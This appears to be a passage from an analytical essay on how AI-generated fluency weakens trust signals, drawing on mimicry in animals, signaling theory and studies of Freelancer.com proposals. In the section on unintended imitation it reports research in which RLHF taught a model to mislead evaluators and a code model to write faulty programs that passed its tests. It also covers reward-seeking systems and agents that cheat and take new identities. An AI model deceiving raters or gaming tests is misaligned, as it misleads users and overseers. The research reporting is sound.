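With M = 1, H = 4 and A = 0.5, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%. When the other food is as good as a mimic, the threshold reaches 100%, so an attack is not worthwhile however common mimics are. *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*, by Kokko, Mappes and Lindström, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a predator that can die of hunger or poison. The predator should avoid the warning pattern when other food is abundant, even if poisonous prey are rare, and take the risk when food is scarce. In *The Effect of Alternative Prey on the Dynamics of Imperfect Batesian and Müllerian Mimicries*, Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004) found that great tits eliminated imperfect mimics when other prey were scarce and largely left them alone when other prey were plentiful.

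The number of defended animals may be a better measure than the share of mimics. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated predators that learn from each attack, slowly forget, and attack a pattern only if they expect it to be as good as their other food. The risk to mimics and defended animals alike depended more on how many defended animals there were than on the ratio between the two.

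Suppose that one bad taste makes a bird avoid a pattern for 20 days, after which it forgets and starts attacking again. If it meets a defended insect every second day on average, it attacks for about 2 days in every 22. Eating mimics in those 2 days doesn't change how long it attacks, because only another bad taste will stop it. If defended insects become five times rarer, the bird attacks for about 10 days in every 30, so every insect with the pattern is at greater risk.

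Honma and colleagues also point out a flaw in many earlier experiments, which kept the total number of prey fixed. Each added mimic replaced a defended animal, so the birds might have been responding to the loss of defended prey. The experiment by He and colleagues had the same design. When the simulation also held the total fixed, more mimics led to more attacks on the defended species, even with other food plentiful.

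Holen and Sherratt (2020) also question the simple rule's assumption that each encounter can be treated by itself. A predator that passes up one animal will meet others, so the value of moving on depends on what else is available. Their review finds that the classic predictions about mimicry hold when defended prey are harmful, but some can reverse when the prey merely give a poor return on effort, perhaps because they are hard to catch. As bad options multiply, moving on becomes less attractive, and a predator may become less choosy.

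### Why high stakes help warnings but undermine trust signals

The trust threshold is L/(G + L), so the share of imitators among the senders showing a display must not exceed the remainder,

G / (G + L).

This reverses the predator's rule, because the numerator of the threshold is the gain for a trustor and the loss for a bird. With a loss of 4 and a gain of 1, a warning still works when almost 80% of the animals showing it are mimics, but a trust signal fails once imitators exceed 20% of those showing it. The gap widens as the loss grows relative to the gain.

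| Harm or loss, as a multiple of the gain | Share of mimics at which a warning stops working | Share of imitators at which a trust signal stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Higher stakes make both birds and trustors more cautious. A cautious bird leaves striped insects alone, which keeps wasps and hoverflies alive, but a cautious trustor declines to use AI systems, which leaves trustworthy ones without users. At stakes of four to one, a trustor declines all 100 fluent AI systems if only 60 are trustworthy, and a bird that faces 60 wasps and 40 hoverflies leaves them all alone. The wasps' signal has worked, because they benefit from being avoided.

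A signal can tolerate fewer imitators when trustors have good alternatives. Suppose a trustor gains G from trusting a genuine signaler, loses L from trusting an imitator, and can get A elsewhere. Trusting the signal is then worthwhile only if the share of imitators is at most (G − A)/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, that limit is 20% when A = 0 and 10% when A = 0.5. A patient who has a good doctor should be harder to win over with a chatbot's confident answer than a patient who has none, even if both would lose as much from bad advice.

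These comparisons follow from the two formulas, and none of the animal experiments directly compared a warning with a trust signal. The comparisons also suggest that some displays by AI systems should remain useful at higher error rates than others. A chatbot's advice to see a doctor works like a warning. If ignoring justified advice does four times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, the user should follow the advice even if nearly 80% of it is unnecessary. A chatbot's assurance that a symptom is harmless works like a trust signal. At the same stakes, the user should ignore such assurances if more than 20% of them are wrong.

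A trustor could behave like the simulated predator, giving up on a display for 20 days after one bad experience and then relying on it again. If they run into an imitator every 10 days on average, they rely on the display a third of the time. Now suppose that trustworthy and untrustworthy systems both double in number, and that the person meets twice as many of each. The share of imitators is unchanged, but bad experiences come every 5 days, and the person relies on the display only a fifth of the time. A trustor who kept an accurate tally of good and bad experiences would rely on the display as much as before. Experiments on people could test which of these two trustors they resemble more closely.

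### Are lures a closer parallel?

Some animals use imitation to get close to a victim. *Distance-dependent costs and benefits of aggressive mimicry in a cleaning symbiosis* (Cote and Cheney, 2004) defines aggressive mimicry as a predatory species resembling something harmless or beneficial to the animal it deceives. The alligator snapping turtle has a growth on its tongue that looks like a worm. A fish that mistakes the growth for a real worm makes the same kind of mistake as a trustor who relies on an imitator, because in both cases the harmful error is accepting the imitation.

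The rule for the victim confirms the likeness. Kloock (2000), in *Aggressive mimicry in the Pirate Spider, Mimetus notius (Aranae; Mimetidae)*, assumes that an animal does best by making its feeding rate as large as possible relative to its death rate. Let A now be the rate at which a fish feeds on other things and m its ordinary death rate. It meets R worm-like objects an hour. A share S of them are worms worth V each, and the remaining share D are lures, each of which kills the fish with probability P if it bites. Taking every worm raises the feeding rate to A + RSV and the death rate to m + RDP. That improves on ignoring them all if

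(A + RSV) / (m + RDP) > A / m.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves Kloock's condition, DPA < SVm. Since S = 1 − D, this becomes

D < Vm / (Vm + PA),

which has the form of the trust rule, with Vm as the gain and PA as the loss. Suppose a worm is worth an hour of ordinary feeding, a lure kills half the fish that bite, and the ordinary chance of dying is 1 in 10,000 per hour. A bite at a lure is then as dangerous as 5,000 ordinary hours, and the fish should ignore worms altogether if more than about one in 5,000 is a lure.

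There is some evidence that victims adjust in this way. Kloock studied a pirate spider that enters other spiders' webs, gives off signals like those of a small intruder, and kills the owner when it responds. Kloock used a version of the model fitted to this species to predict how cautious web owners would be at sites with different numbers of pirate spiders. Owners from sites where the model predicted caution took fewer risks with pirate spiders, but not with ordinary intruders.

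Lures also work better when they are rare. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off other reef fish. The bluestriped fangblenny looks like a young cleaner wrasse but tears off flesh and scales. *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis* reports that the blennies' attacks succeeded more often where blennies were rarer relative to the wrasse. The attacks also succeeded more often on reefs with more potential victims, perhaps because each fish suffered fewer bites and had less chance to learn.

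The cleaner fish are probably a better guide to AI than the snapping turtle, since a person who relies on a bad system usually survives to learn from it. They also show how learning about a trust signal differs from learning about a warning. A bird that avoids stripes never discovers that hoverflies are harmless, whereas a fish that trusts the cleaner's colours gets bitten by the impostor. According to *Who Resembles Whom?*, fish pose for another impostor, the false cleanerfish, just as they do for the real cleaner, and one fish may pose for the same impostor several times in quick succession before it starts to keep away. Experienced fish learn to avoid or attack it. A bite is hard to miss, but wrong answers can look just like right ones, and the students who got no feedback in the physics experiments had nothing comparable to learn from.

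## Does the spread of capable AI systems dilute signals by itself?

In Spence's signaling model, job applicants know how able they are and decide how much education to buy. A chatbot may not choose between a fluent style and a cheaper one, and it doesn't pay for either. We should therefore check that the model fits capable AI systems before asking what happens to signals as those systems multiply.

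### Who chooses the display and who pays for it

Usually the developer does both. Liao and Sundar treat the cues in an AI product as decisions by the people who build it, and they consider how much those people must invest to present each cue believably. An accuracy figure takes less investment than a usable visual explanation of how a model reached its answer, and audits and outside endorsements take a lot of time and effort. Liao and Sundar want the industry to prefer cues that require more investment, to guard against deception, though they worry about shutting out small firms. But a wealthy developer can pay for a polished explanation whether or not its model is reliable. As in the trust game, the required investment keeps imitators out only if it is larger for an unreliable model.

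Fluency fails that test. The developer pays for it during training, and after that a wrong answer costs about as much to generate as a right one. When a person uses an AI system to write a job application, the sender is that person, who pays for a subscription and spends a few minutes.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, defines a signal as any observable output that others can use to form beliefs about the sender, whether that sender is an organisation, an individual developer or an AI system. Companies can't choose which of their outputs people treat as signals. A sender also doesn't need to intend a signal, and Rosenstock warns that anyone who assumes intent will mistake a doubt about a signal's meaning for an accusation of bad faith.

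Some philosophers would object that an AI system can't take part in trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Genuine trust depends on the trusted party's good will or its response to commitments. An AI system has neither, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but they can't trust it. If so, a chatbot's confident tone is perhaps not a signal at all.

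The argument may be correct, but it changes little here. Everett and colleagues point out that people treat AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy anyway. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People form these impressions from small cues, so a system can look more or less reliable than it is. Bayes' rule also doesn't require a sender with motives. A chair's creak, for example, is informative if bad chairs creak more often than good ones.

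The objection holds on one point. In Spence's theory, display rates respond to rewards because senders choose their displays. If AI systems don't choose theirs, something else has to make the rates respond.

### Imitation that nobody intends

Mimicry in animals arises through natural selection. Hoverflies have stripes because striped ones survived more often, not because any hoverfly decided to have them. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2024) describes a mimic as having a surface feature that selection or a designer has made to resemble a feature of something else, because some audience takes that feature as a sign of a hidden quality. The paper is concerned with consciousness, but its account applies equally well to competence. People who know a subject tend to write about it in a certain way, and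 a language model trained on their writing can learn to write that way without acquiring the knowledge.

Models seem to pick up some trust cues without anyone pointing them out. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo and Churina, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small language models as they processed texts that people would find more or less trustworthy. The activity differed between the two kinds of text, and the differences were most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and accountability. This shows that the models register such cues, but not that they use them when they write.

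Later training can make a model produce the cues habitually. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this method on a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two possible answers was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the evaluators accepted its answers more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

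Similarly, a model trained to write programs learned to write faulty ones that passed its tests, though nobody had asked it to. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators tended to check programs with two or three simple tests. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were short of time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the same thing could happen wherever a wrong answer can impress a rater.

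A display can spread even if the reward ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with an equation that George Price devised for biological evolution. Give every possible answer a score s for some trait, such as an assured tone, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer's score stays the same, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

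ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, for whatever reason. Suppose half of a model's answers sound assured and half sound hesitant, and that 60% of the assured answers and 40% of the hesitant ones are right. A training step makes every right answer 10% more probable and every wrong one 10% less probable. The share of assured answers rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.51, although the reward depended only on correctness.

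At this step, wrong answers are no more likely to sound assured than before, so there is no imitation yet. Imitation begins when the habit carries over to wrong answers. Soubki and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint about which option to choose. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost all of them, including wrong ones. When they were right only a quarter of the time, which is no better than chance with four options, it did not develop the habit. Price's equation tracked these changes closely, but it only accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast them.

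Some training may go further and produce systems that aim at the reward itself. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests this becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. Such a system would be more like one of Spence's applicants, since it could adjust what it displays to whatever the trustor rewards.

### What a system's type is

An AI system's type also has to mean its reliability on a given kind of task at a given time. Spence's workers are more or less productive overall, but an AI system's reliability varies with the task, as Hardin's view of trust implies, and with time, because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. Liao and Sundar, drawing on automation research, add that a user's trust should change when the system does. A test report on last spring's version is therefore weak evidence about this autumn's, even if the product has kept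 its name and reviews.

The trust threshold also depends on the stakes. A system that is right 85% of the time counts as trustworthy when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not when it does nine times as much.

### Why numbers cancel out

Return to the 100 systems of which 60 are trustworthy, where a system with the outside tester's good report was trustworthy with probability 54/62, or 0.87. Now let there be ten times as many systems in the same mix. The report goes to 540 trustworthy systems and 80 untrustworthy ones, and 540/620 is still 0.87. With N systems, Bayes' rule gives

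Npa / (Npa + N(1 − p)b),

and N cancels. Growth in numbers doesn't dilute a signal by itself. It has to bring a change in the display rates, a and b, or in the share of trustworthy systems, p.

Easier imitation changes the rate at which untrustworthy systems get the report. When that rate rose from a fifth to a half, the probability that a system with the report was trustworthy dropped to 54/74, or 0.73. The entry of untrustworthy systems changes their share of all systems. Suppose the test is as hard to cheat as before, but 60 new untrustworthy systems arrive, perhaps because almost anyone can now put a chat window on top of someone else's model. A fifth of the 100 untrustworthy systems get the report, which is 20, and the probability is again 54/74.

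A trustor with a threshold of 0.8 stops relying on the report in both cases, and can't tell from the report's failures which change has happened. But the report has become less informative only in the first case, where it raises the estimate from 0.60 to 0.73. After the newcomers enter, it raises the estimate from 0.375 to 0.73, a bigger rise than the original one. Strictly speaking, the newcomers have made the market worse without diluting the report, and a trustor needs the report more than before.

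Raw counts are also a poor measure of entry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard that gives AI agents public identities and reviews on blockchains. The standard attracted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains between late January and mid-May 2026. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live address where a customer could reach them.

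### What larger numbers do change

When people use more systems, they meet more imitators. Someone who uses one system with the good report has a 13% chance of picking an untrustworthy one. The chance of picking at least one rises to 75% for someone who uses ten. The share of imitators is the same, but most people who use ten systems will have had a bad experience, which is enough to put off a trustor who behaves like the simulated predator.

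As systems multiply, each may also be checked less. Suppose users write 10,000 reviews in total, and the display is a score of at least 90% positive. With 100 systems, each gets 100 reviews, and a system that is right 70% of the time has practically no chance of reaching that score. With 1,000 systems, each gets ten reviews, and the same system has a 15% chance of getting at least nine positive ones. Adding systems therefore dilutes the score by raising b.

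Checking a smaller share of systems also makes imitation more profitable. Suppose an imitator gains 1 from being trusted and is fined 4 if an auditor catches it. If auditors examine half of all systems, the average fine is 2, which is more than the gain. If the number of systems grows tenfold and the number of audits stays the same, auditors examine one system in twenty, and the average fine falls to 0.2, which is less than the gain.

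*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who check AI systems themselves. Making a system safe costs its developer extra, releasing an unsafe one brings a penalty, and users pay for each check. Suppose a developer earns 1 per round from a user over ten rounds, with an extra cost of 0.3 per round for a safe system and a penalty of 0.1 per round for an unsafe one. If the user never checks, a safe system earns the developer 0.7 a round and an unsafe one 0.9. If the user checks and leaves after the first bad round, the unsafe system earns 0.9 only once, or 0.09 a round on average, so the safe system earns more. But once every system is safe, users who stop checking do better than those who keep paying for checks, and unsafe systems can return.

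Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI arises when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do occasionally. Their model doesn't include the number of rival AI products, but more products should make checking harder, because fewer people share what they learn about each one.

Checking also deters less if a sender can drop a bad record and start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that gets more work when it has a good reputation. In each round the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or take some of the money they have entrusted to it and start over with a damaged or blank reputation. Suppose customers entrust it with 100 a round, the fee is 10 and a cheating agent can take 50. Cheating then brings in 40 more than honesty in that round.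 If a new identity costs 5 and earns nothing until customers return, cheating pays if they return within three rounds but not if they take four. The full model also includes the cost of good service and the lower value of later income. A better reputation doesn't necessarily make cheating less attractive, because it raises both future fees and the sum available to steal.

When cheats can easily take new names, a clean record stops being informative, and honest newcomers come under suspicion too. Good records can also be cheap to fake. On the ERC-8004 registries, forging or wrecking a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the suspect reviews, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart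 Chain and 87% on Base had no valid reviews left.

This sort of fraud is easier to hide among large numbers, since one more new name among 170,000 attracts little attention, but it depends on names that can't be traced to anyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a verified human owner, so that a reputation system can disregard many endorsements from the same person. That would make forgery harder without reducing the number of agents.

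### When pooling is good news

A display can also stop distinguishing trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones because nearly all of them have become competent. Suppose 38 of the 40 untrustworthy systems become reliable and every system gets the good report. The report no longer helps anyone choose, but 98 systems in 100 are now trustworthy. A trustor who gains 1 from each of those and loses 4 on each of the other two ends up 90 ahead by relying on all 100. At the start, the same trustor ended up 22 ahead by relying only on systems with the good report. The closest parallel in animals is Müllerian mimicry, in which several species that all sting or taste bad share a warning pattern. A bird can't tell these species apart, but it has little need to because all of them are worth avoiding.

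Whether pooling is good for a trustor depends on what they have at stake. Someone who would lose 99 times as much from a bad system as they would gain from a good one needs to be 99% sure that a system is good before relying on it. If only 98 in 100 systems are good, this person would still benefit from a test that identified the two bad ones. Even when nearly all systems can do one kind of task well, people give them harder work as they improve, and the systems may differ again on that work while sounding just as assured. Everett and colleagues also note that a capable system can still be deceptive.

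### Telling the causes apart

The table follows the tester's report through each change.

| Change | Systems | Trustworthy share | Trustworthy systems with the report | Untrustworthy systems with the report | Chance that a system with the report is trustworthy | Chance that a system without it is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
| Ten times as many, same mix | 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |
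| Cheaper imitation | 100 | 60% | 90% | 50% | 73% | 23% |
| Sixty untrustworthy newcomers | 160 | 38% | 90% | 20% | 73% | 7% |
| Nearly all become reliable | 100 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | No such systems |

The systems without the report help show whether easier imitation or the entry of new systems diluted the signal. Easier imitation makes this group look slightly better, because some of the bad systems have left it, while entry makes it look much worse. It helps even more to measure how often the signal appears separately for reliable and unreliable systems, or for right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues came close to doing this. In their experiment, accuracy hardly changed but evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers, which fits easier imitation. Studies of how confident AI systems sound when they are right and when they are wrong measure both rates directly.

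These are only the immediate effects. If senders and trustors then settle into the partly honest outcome of the trust game, trust in the display should fall if it becomes even easier to imitate, while further entry should reduce the share of untrustworthy systems that imitate it.

If the problem is too little checking, displays should become reliable signals again when the number of auditors or reviewers catches up with the number of systems, even if displays are still as easy to produce. If senders are escaping bad records by taking new names, failures should be concentrated among those names, and trustors should start to pay more for old ones. If people are only meeting more imitators, their trust should fall even though the failure rate among systems with the display has not risen. In the benign case, that failure rate falls, and people who rely on every system do well.

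A single new AI model can cause several of these changes at once. It may improve the prose of weak products, attract careless newcomers and make good products more reliable, and we can't tell from a market-wide fall in trust how much each contributed. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the senders stay the same and only their tools change. For example, if the same group of people applies for the same jobs before and after getting an AI writing assistant, p should hardly move, and any loss of information in their letters comes from easier imitation.

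## What happened when AI made a costly signal cheap?

The best record of people sending the same signal before and after AI could write it for them comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as repairing a website, and freelancers compete for them. Each applicant names a price and writes a brief proposal. The employer sees a ranked list of applicants, messages some privately and hires one or nobody. The employer is the trustor, the freelancer is the sender, and the display is a proposal tailored to the job. In April 2023 the platform gave some freelancers a button that wrote the proposal for them. Two research teams could follow what happened to the display because the platform stores applications, clicks and the ratings of finished jobs.

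### What a tailored proposal used to show

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine questions worth up to two points each. Five were about the job itself, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood how complex the task was, and four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and the total was scaled to run from 0 to 18. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same freelancer scored zero on the job-specific questions, so a flawless letter pasted into every application could score only about 5.

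They also timed each freelancer from the first click on a job to the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Even that little time can make a proposal a costly signal, because nearly all applications fail. On the same platform in early 2023, about 0.6% of applications for programming and marketing jobs won an offer. The average winning price in Galdin and Silbert's earlier data was $113, so an application brought in roughly 70 cents on average, before subtracting the cost of doing the work. Two more minutes on every application is a lot for that return.

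Galdin and Silbert explain the signal as Spence would. Abler freelancers find it easier to write a tailored proposal, so they put more effort into it. The data fit each step of this account. Proposals by the same freelancer scored higher when they took longer to write. Among hired freelancers, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the job ended with a five-star rating. Much of that link disappeared once Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time spent, which employers couldn't see, so a high score seems to have mattered largely as a sign of effort.

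Employers were also willing to pay for a higher score. Raising it by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Almost all of this effect came from the job-specific questions, where a standard deviation was worth about $27, compared with about $7 on the general ones. This makes sense if employers cared about effort, because a freelancer can polish one general letter and reuse it for many jobs.

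This evidence is limited because only hired freelancers get ratings. Those who won jobs with generic proposals probably had other strengths, which would make tailoring look less useful than it was.

### After the button

By spring 2024 the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9. The value to a freelancer of a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring had dropped from $26 to $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each extra point had fallen even more, from about $9 to about $3. Employers had begun to give tailoring less weight soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they gave it still less once the platform had its own tool.

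The score also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although the time a freelancer spent still predicted them almost as well as before. Freelancers still differed in how much care they took, and more careful freelancers still did better work, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to get lower scores. Scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike, but employers could no longer learn much from the differences.

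It is a little odd that employers kept paying $15 for tailoring that no longer predicted a good rating. They may have been slow to adjust, or tailoring may still have reflected something that ratings don't capture. The second comparison also includes only 1,659 hires, so it could have missed a weak link between tailoring and ratings.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the launch, using 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in vocabulary between the letter and the job post, on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere. This measure is easy to compute and check, but a letter can score higher by repeating the employer's words. In one of their examples, an employer wants a scrolling section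 for a website and suggests a way to switch it on. The AI-written letter presents that suggestion as the freelancer's own solution and scores 0.54, compared with an average of about 0.11 before the tool.

The tool launched without notice, and only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans got access. Employers could not see who had it. Cui and colleagues could therefore compare 3,853 freelancers who had access with 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. The two groups' letters had been similarly tailored beforehand. Access raised the tailoring score by 19% on average, although freelancers with access used the tool for fewer than one letter in five. For letters written with the tool, the estimated increase was about 160%. Freelancers whose earlier letters had been the most generic gained the most, as one would expect if the tool mainly made imitation easier.

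OpenAI released GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, five weeks before the launch. This complicates the estimates, which assume that GPT-4's influence had levelled off within a month.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. This is a before-and-after comparison, so outside chatbots, whose use the platform doesn't record, may have caused part of the drop. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of those other letters were probably written with ChatGPT, but a freelancer who still wrote every letter by hand had no way to prove it and probably got less credit than before.

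Cui and colleagues think some employers may have recognised AI writing, because the fall was steeper for letters written with the tool. Galdin and Silbert's estimates point the other way. Among applications with the same price, reputation and tailoring score, employers were somewhat more likely to choose one written with the tool.

Human effort still had some value. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Employers may have noticed something in the edited letters that neither measure of tailoring captures. Freelancers may also edit more carefully when a job suits them.

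### The turn to reputation

As tailoring lost its value, employers relied more on freelancers' records. The platform gives each freelancer a reputation score based on past reviews and uses it to rank applicants. After the launch, the link between this score and callbacks grew 22% stronger, but the link between the score and final offers barely changed.

Galdin and Silbert's figures suggest a larger shift over a longer period. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation was worth $28, and the same increase in tailoring was worth $26. By spring 2024, reputation was worth $46 and tailoring $15. Part of this shift may come from employers' lack of time. Each job was drawing about twice as many applications as before, and an employer who can't read them all may start at the top of the platform's ranking.

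A good track record is harder to fake than a good letter because a freelancer needs paying customers to build one, but this also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A capable newcomer could once beat a better-known rival by writing a careful proposal, and that has become harder. Among employers who had hired on the platform before the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, compared with 28.5% among the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change because they knew what applications used to look like. Few employers hire often enough to have learned it from a string of bad hires.

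### Large losses or none?

The two studies seem to disagree about how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, with each freelancer choosing a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. They inferred each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from those choices. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers could go only by price and what the platform showed about each applicant. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, reports these simulated results as changes that actually took place on the platform.

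Price explains much of the result. More capable freelancers tend to need more money for a job, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. When employers can't see what the extra money buys, they hire cheaper freelancers instead. Freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and cost fared worst, with employers hiring them 24% less often.

Cui and colleagues examined observed outcomes up to September 2023 and found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. Average bids and average winning prices also held steady.

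Most of these findings are compatible. In the simulation, the share of jobs that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, and the total benefit to employers and freelancers falls by 1%. Employers gain very slightly, because they pay less for the weaker freelancers they hire. The large change is in who gets the work, which Cui and colleagues could not detect because they had no measure of ability.

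The studies differ on pay. The winning price falls by 5% in the simulation, but the real one didn't change in the months after the launch. However, the simulation removes the signal completely and lets the market settle, while the real tool weakened the signal by about half and the data end after five months. In Galdin and Silbert's longer record, the average winning price fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after, though many other things changed between 2021 and 2024.

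Cui and colleagues suspect that reputation partly replaced proposals as a signal to employers, which would explain why hiring held up. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that it can't, because reputation, country and speed of applying together account for only about 3% of the differences in ability among freelancers. If that is right, employers hired as often as before but chose less well.

I would put less weight on the 3% than on the rest of their evidence, since "ability" in the model has a narrow meaning.

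Ability in the simulation means the part of a freelancer's skill that a proposal could show, inferred from effort and price rather than from the quality of finished work. Someone who writes much more careful proposals may be only a slightly better programmer. The simulation also holds everything else fixed, including any help that AI gives with the coding itself. In the real data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level, which doesn't suggest a collapse in the quality of hires. But AI may have helped weaker freelancers finish jobs they would otherwise have abandoned. Neither data set runs past July 2024, so neither shows how the market has changed since.

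### Cheaper imitation or more applicants?

After ChatGPT's release, Freelancer.com drew more applications from weak newcomers, and tailored proposals became less informative. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share sent by people who had never won a job there rose from about 13% to 21%. The value of each point of tailoring fell by almost two thirds, which the influx of weak newcomers alone would not explain.

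The timing and the comparisons also suggest that tailored letters became a weaker signal because they were easier to imitate. Cui and colleagues compared each freelancer's more tailored letters with the same person's less tailored ones, so a change in who applied can't easily explain the weaker link between tailoring and callbacks. They saw no large jump in applications after the launch, probably because membership plans cap how many a freelancer can send, yet the link weakened within the first month. Extra applicants probably made the loss of this signal worse for employers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job after ChatGPT, up from 12, but that these were a much smaller share of the applications received.

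### Pitches, papers and essays

Neither Freelancer.com study could check ability directly. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) could in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, because their 2023 experiment involved 343 people whose backgrounds they knew. Each had experience in one field, such as data science, and none in another, such as management consulting. They wrote pitches in both fields, first unaided and then with the option of using ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience then judged which writers were experts, knowing which pitches ChatGPT might have helped with.

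Access to ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, by 6% to 9%. The loss is modest partly because the pitches carried little information to begin with. Over the whole experiment, evaluators put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of experts' pitches and 32% of non-experts' pitches. Seeing a pitch that convincing should multiply the odds that its writer is an expert by only about 1.15.

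ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate at judging writers from non-English-speaking countries. It helped the experts among these writers more than the non-experts, possibly because the experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to steer it. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that the effect on screening depends on who gains more from the tool. As in Spence's model, the gap between the two types matters, and a tool that makes writing easier for everyone can widen or close that gap.

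Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review, up to June 2024. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to do so. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

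Complex prose is still informative to a reviewer who knows whether AI helped write it, but it points in opposite directions in the two cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know can't tell which way to read it. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will fall back on the authors' names and universities, much as employers fell back on reputation scores. Their study doesn't establish that AI caused the reversal, because researchers who chose to use AI may have differed from the rest, and the detector misses anyone who heavily rewrote AI-generated text.

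Lenders may be moving the same way. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) models lenders' decisions on an online credit platform and finds that when borrowers use ChatGPT, lenders can learn less from an application's text and more credit goes to the wrong people. Lenders who respond to this rely more on hard information, meaning facts and figures they can check.

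The most recent case is university admissions, where readers can sometimes spot AI-written essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants sent at least one essay that a detection tool flagged as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade it. The tool flagged almost none from before ChatGPT. Essays improved, especially in grammar and clarity.

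Applicants who used AI were less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't, by about 1.5 percentage points for each AI-written essay, or 3.5 points for a typical user. The programme did not screen essays for AI, so Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which essays were AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would identify the AI-written one about 70% of the time. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain some of the gap in admissions.

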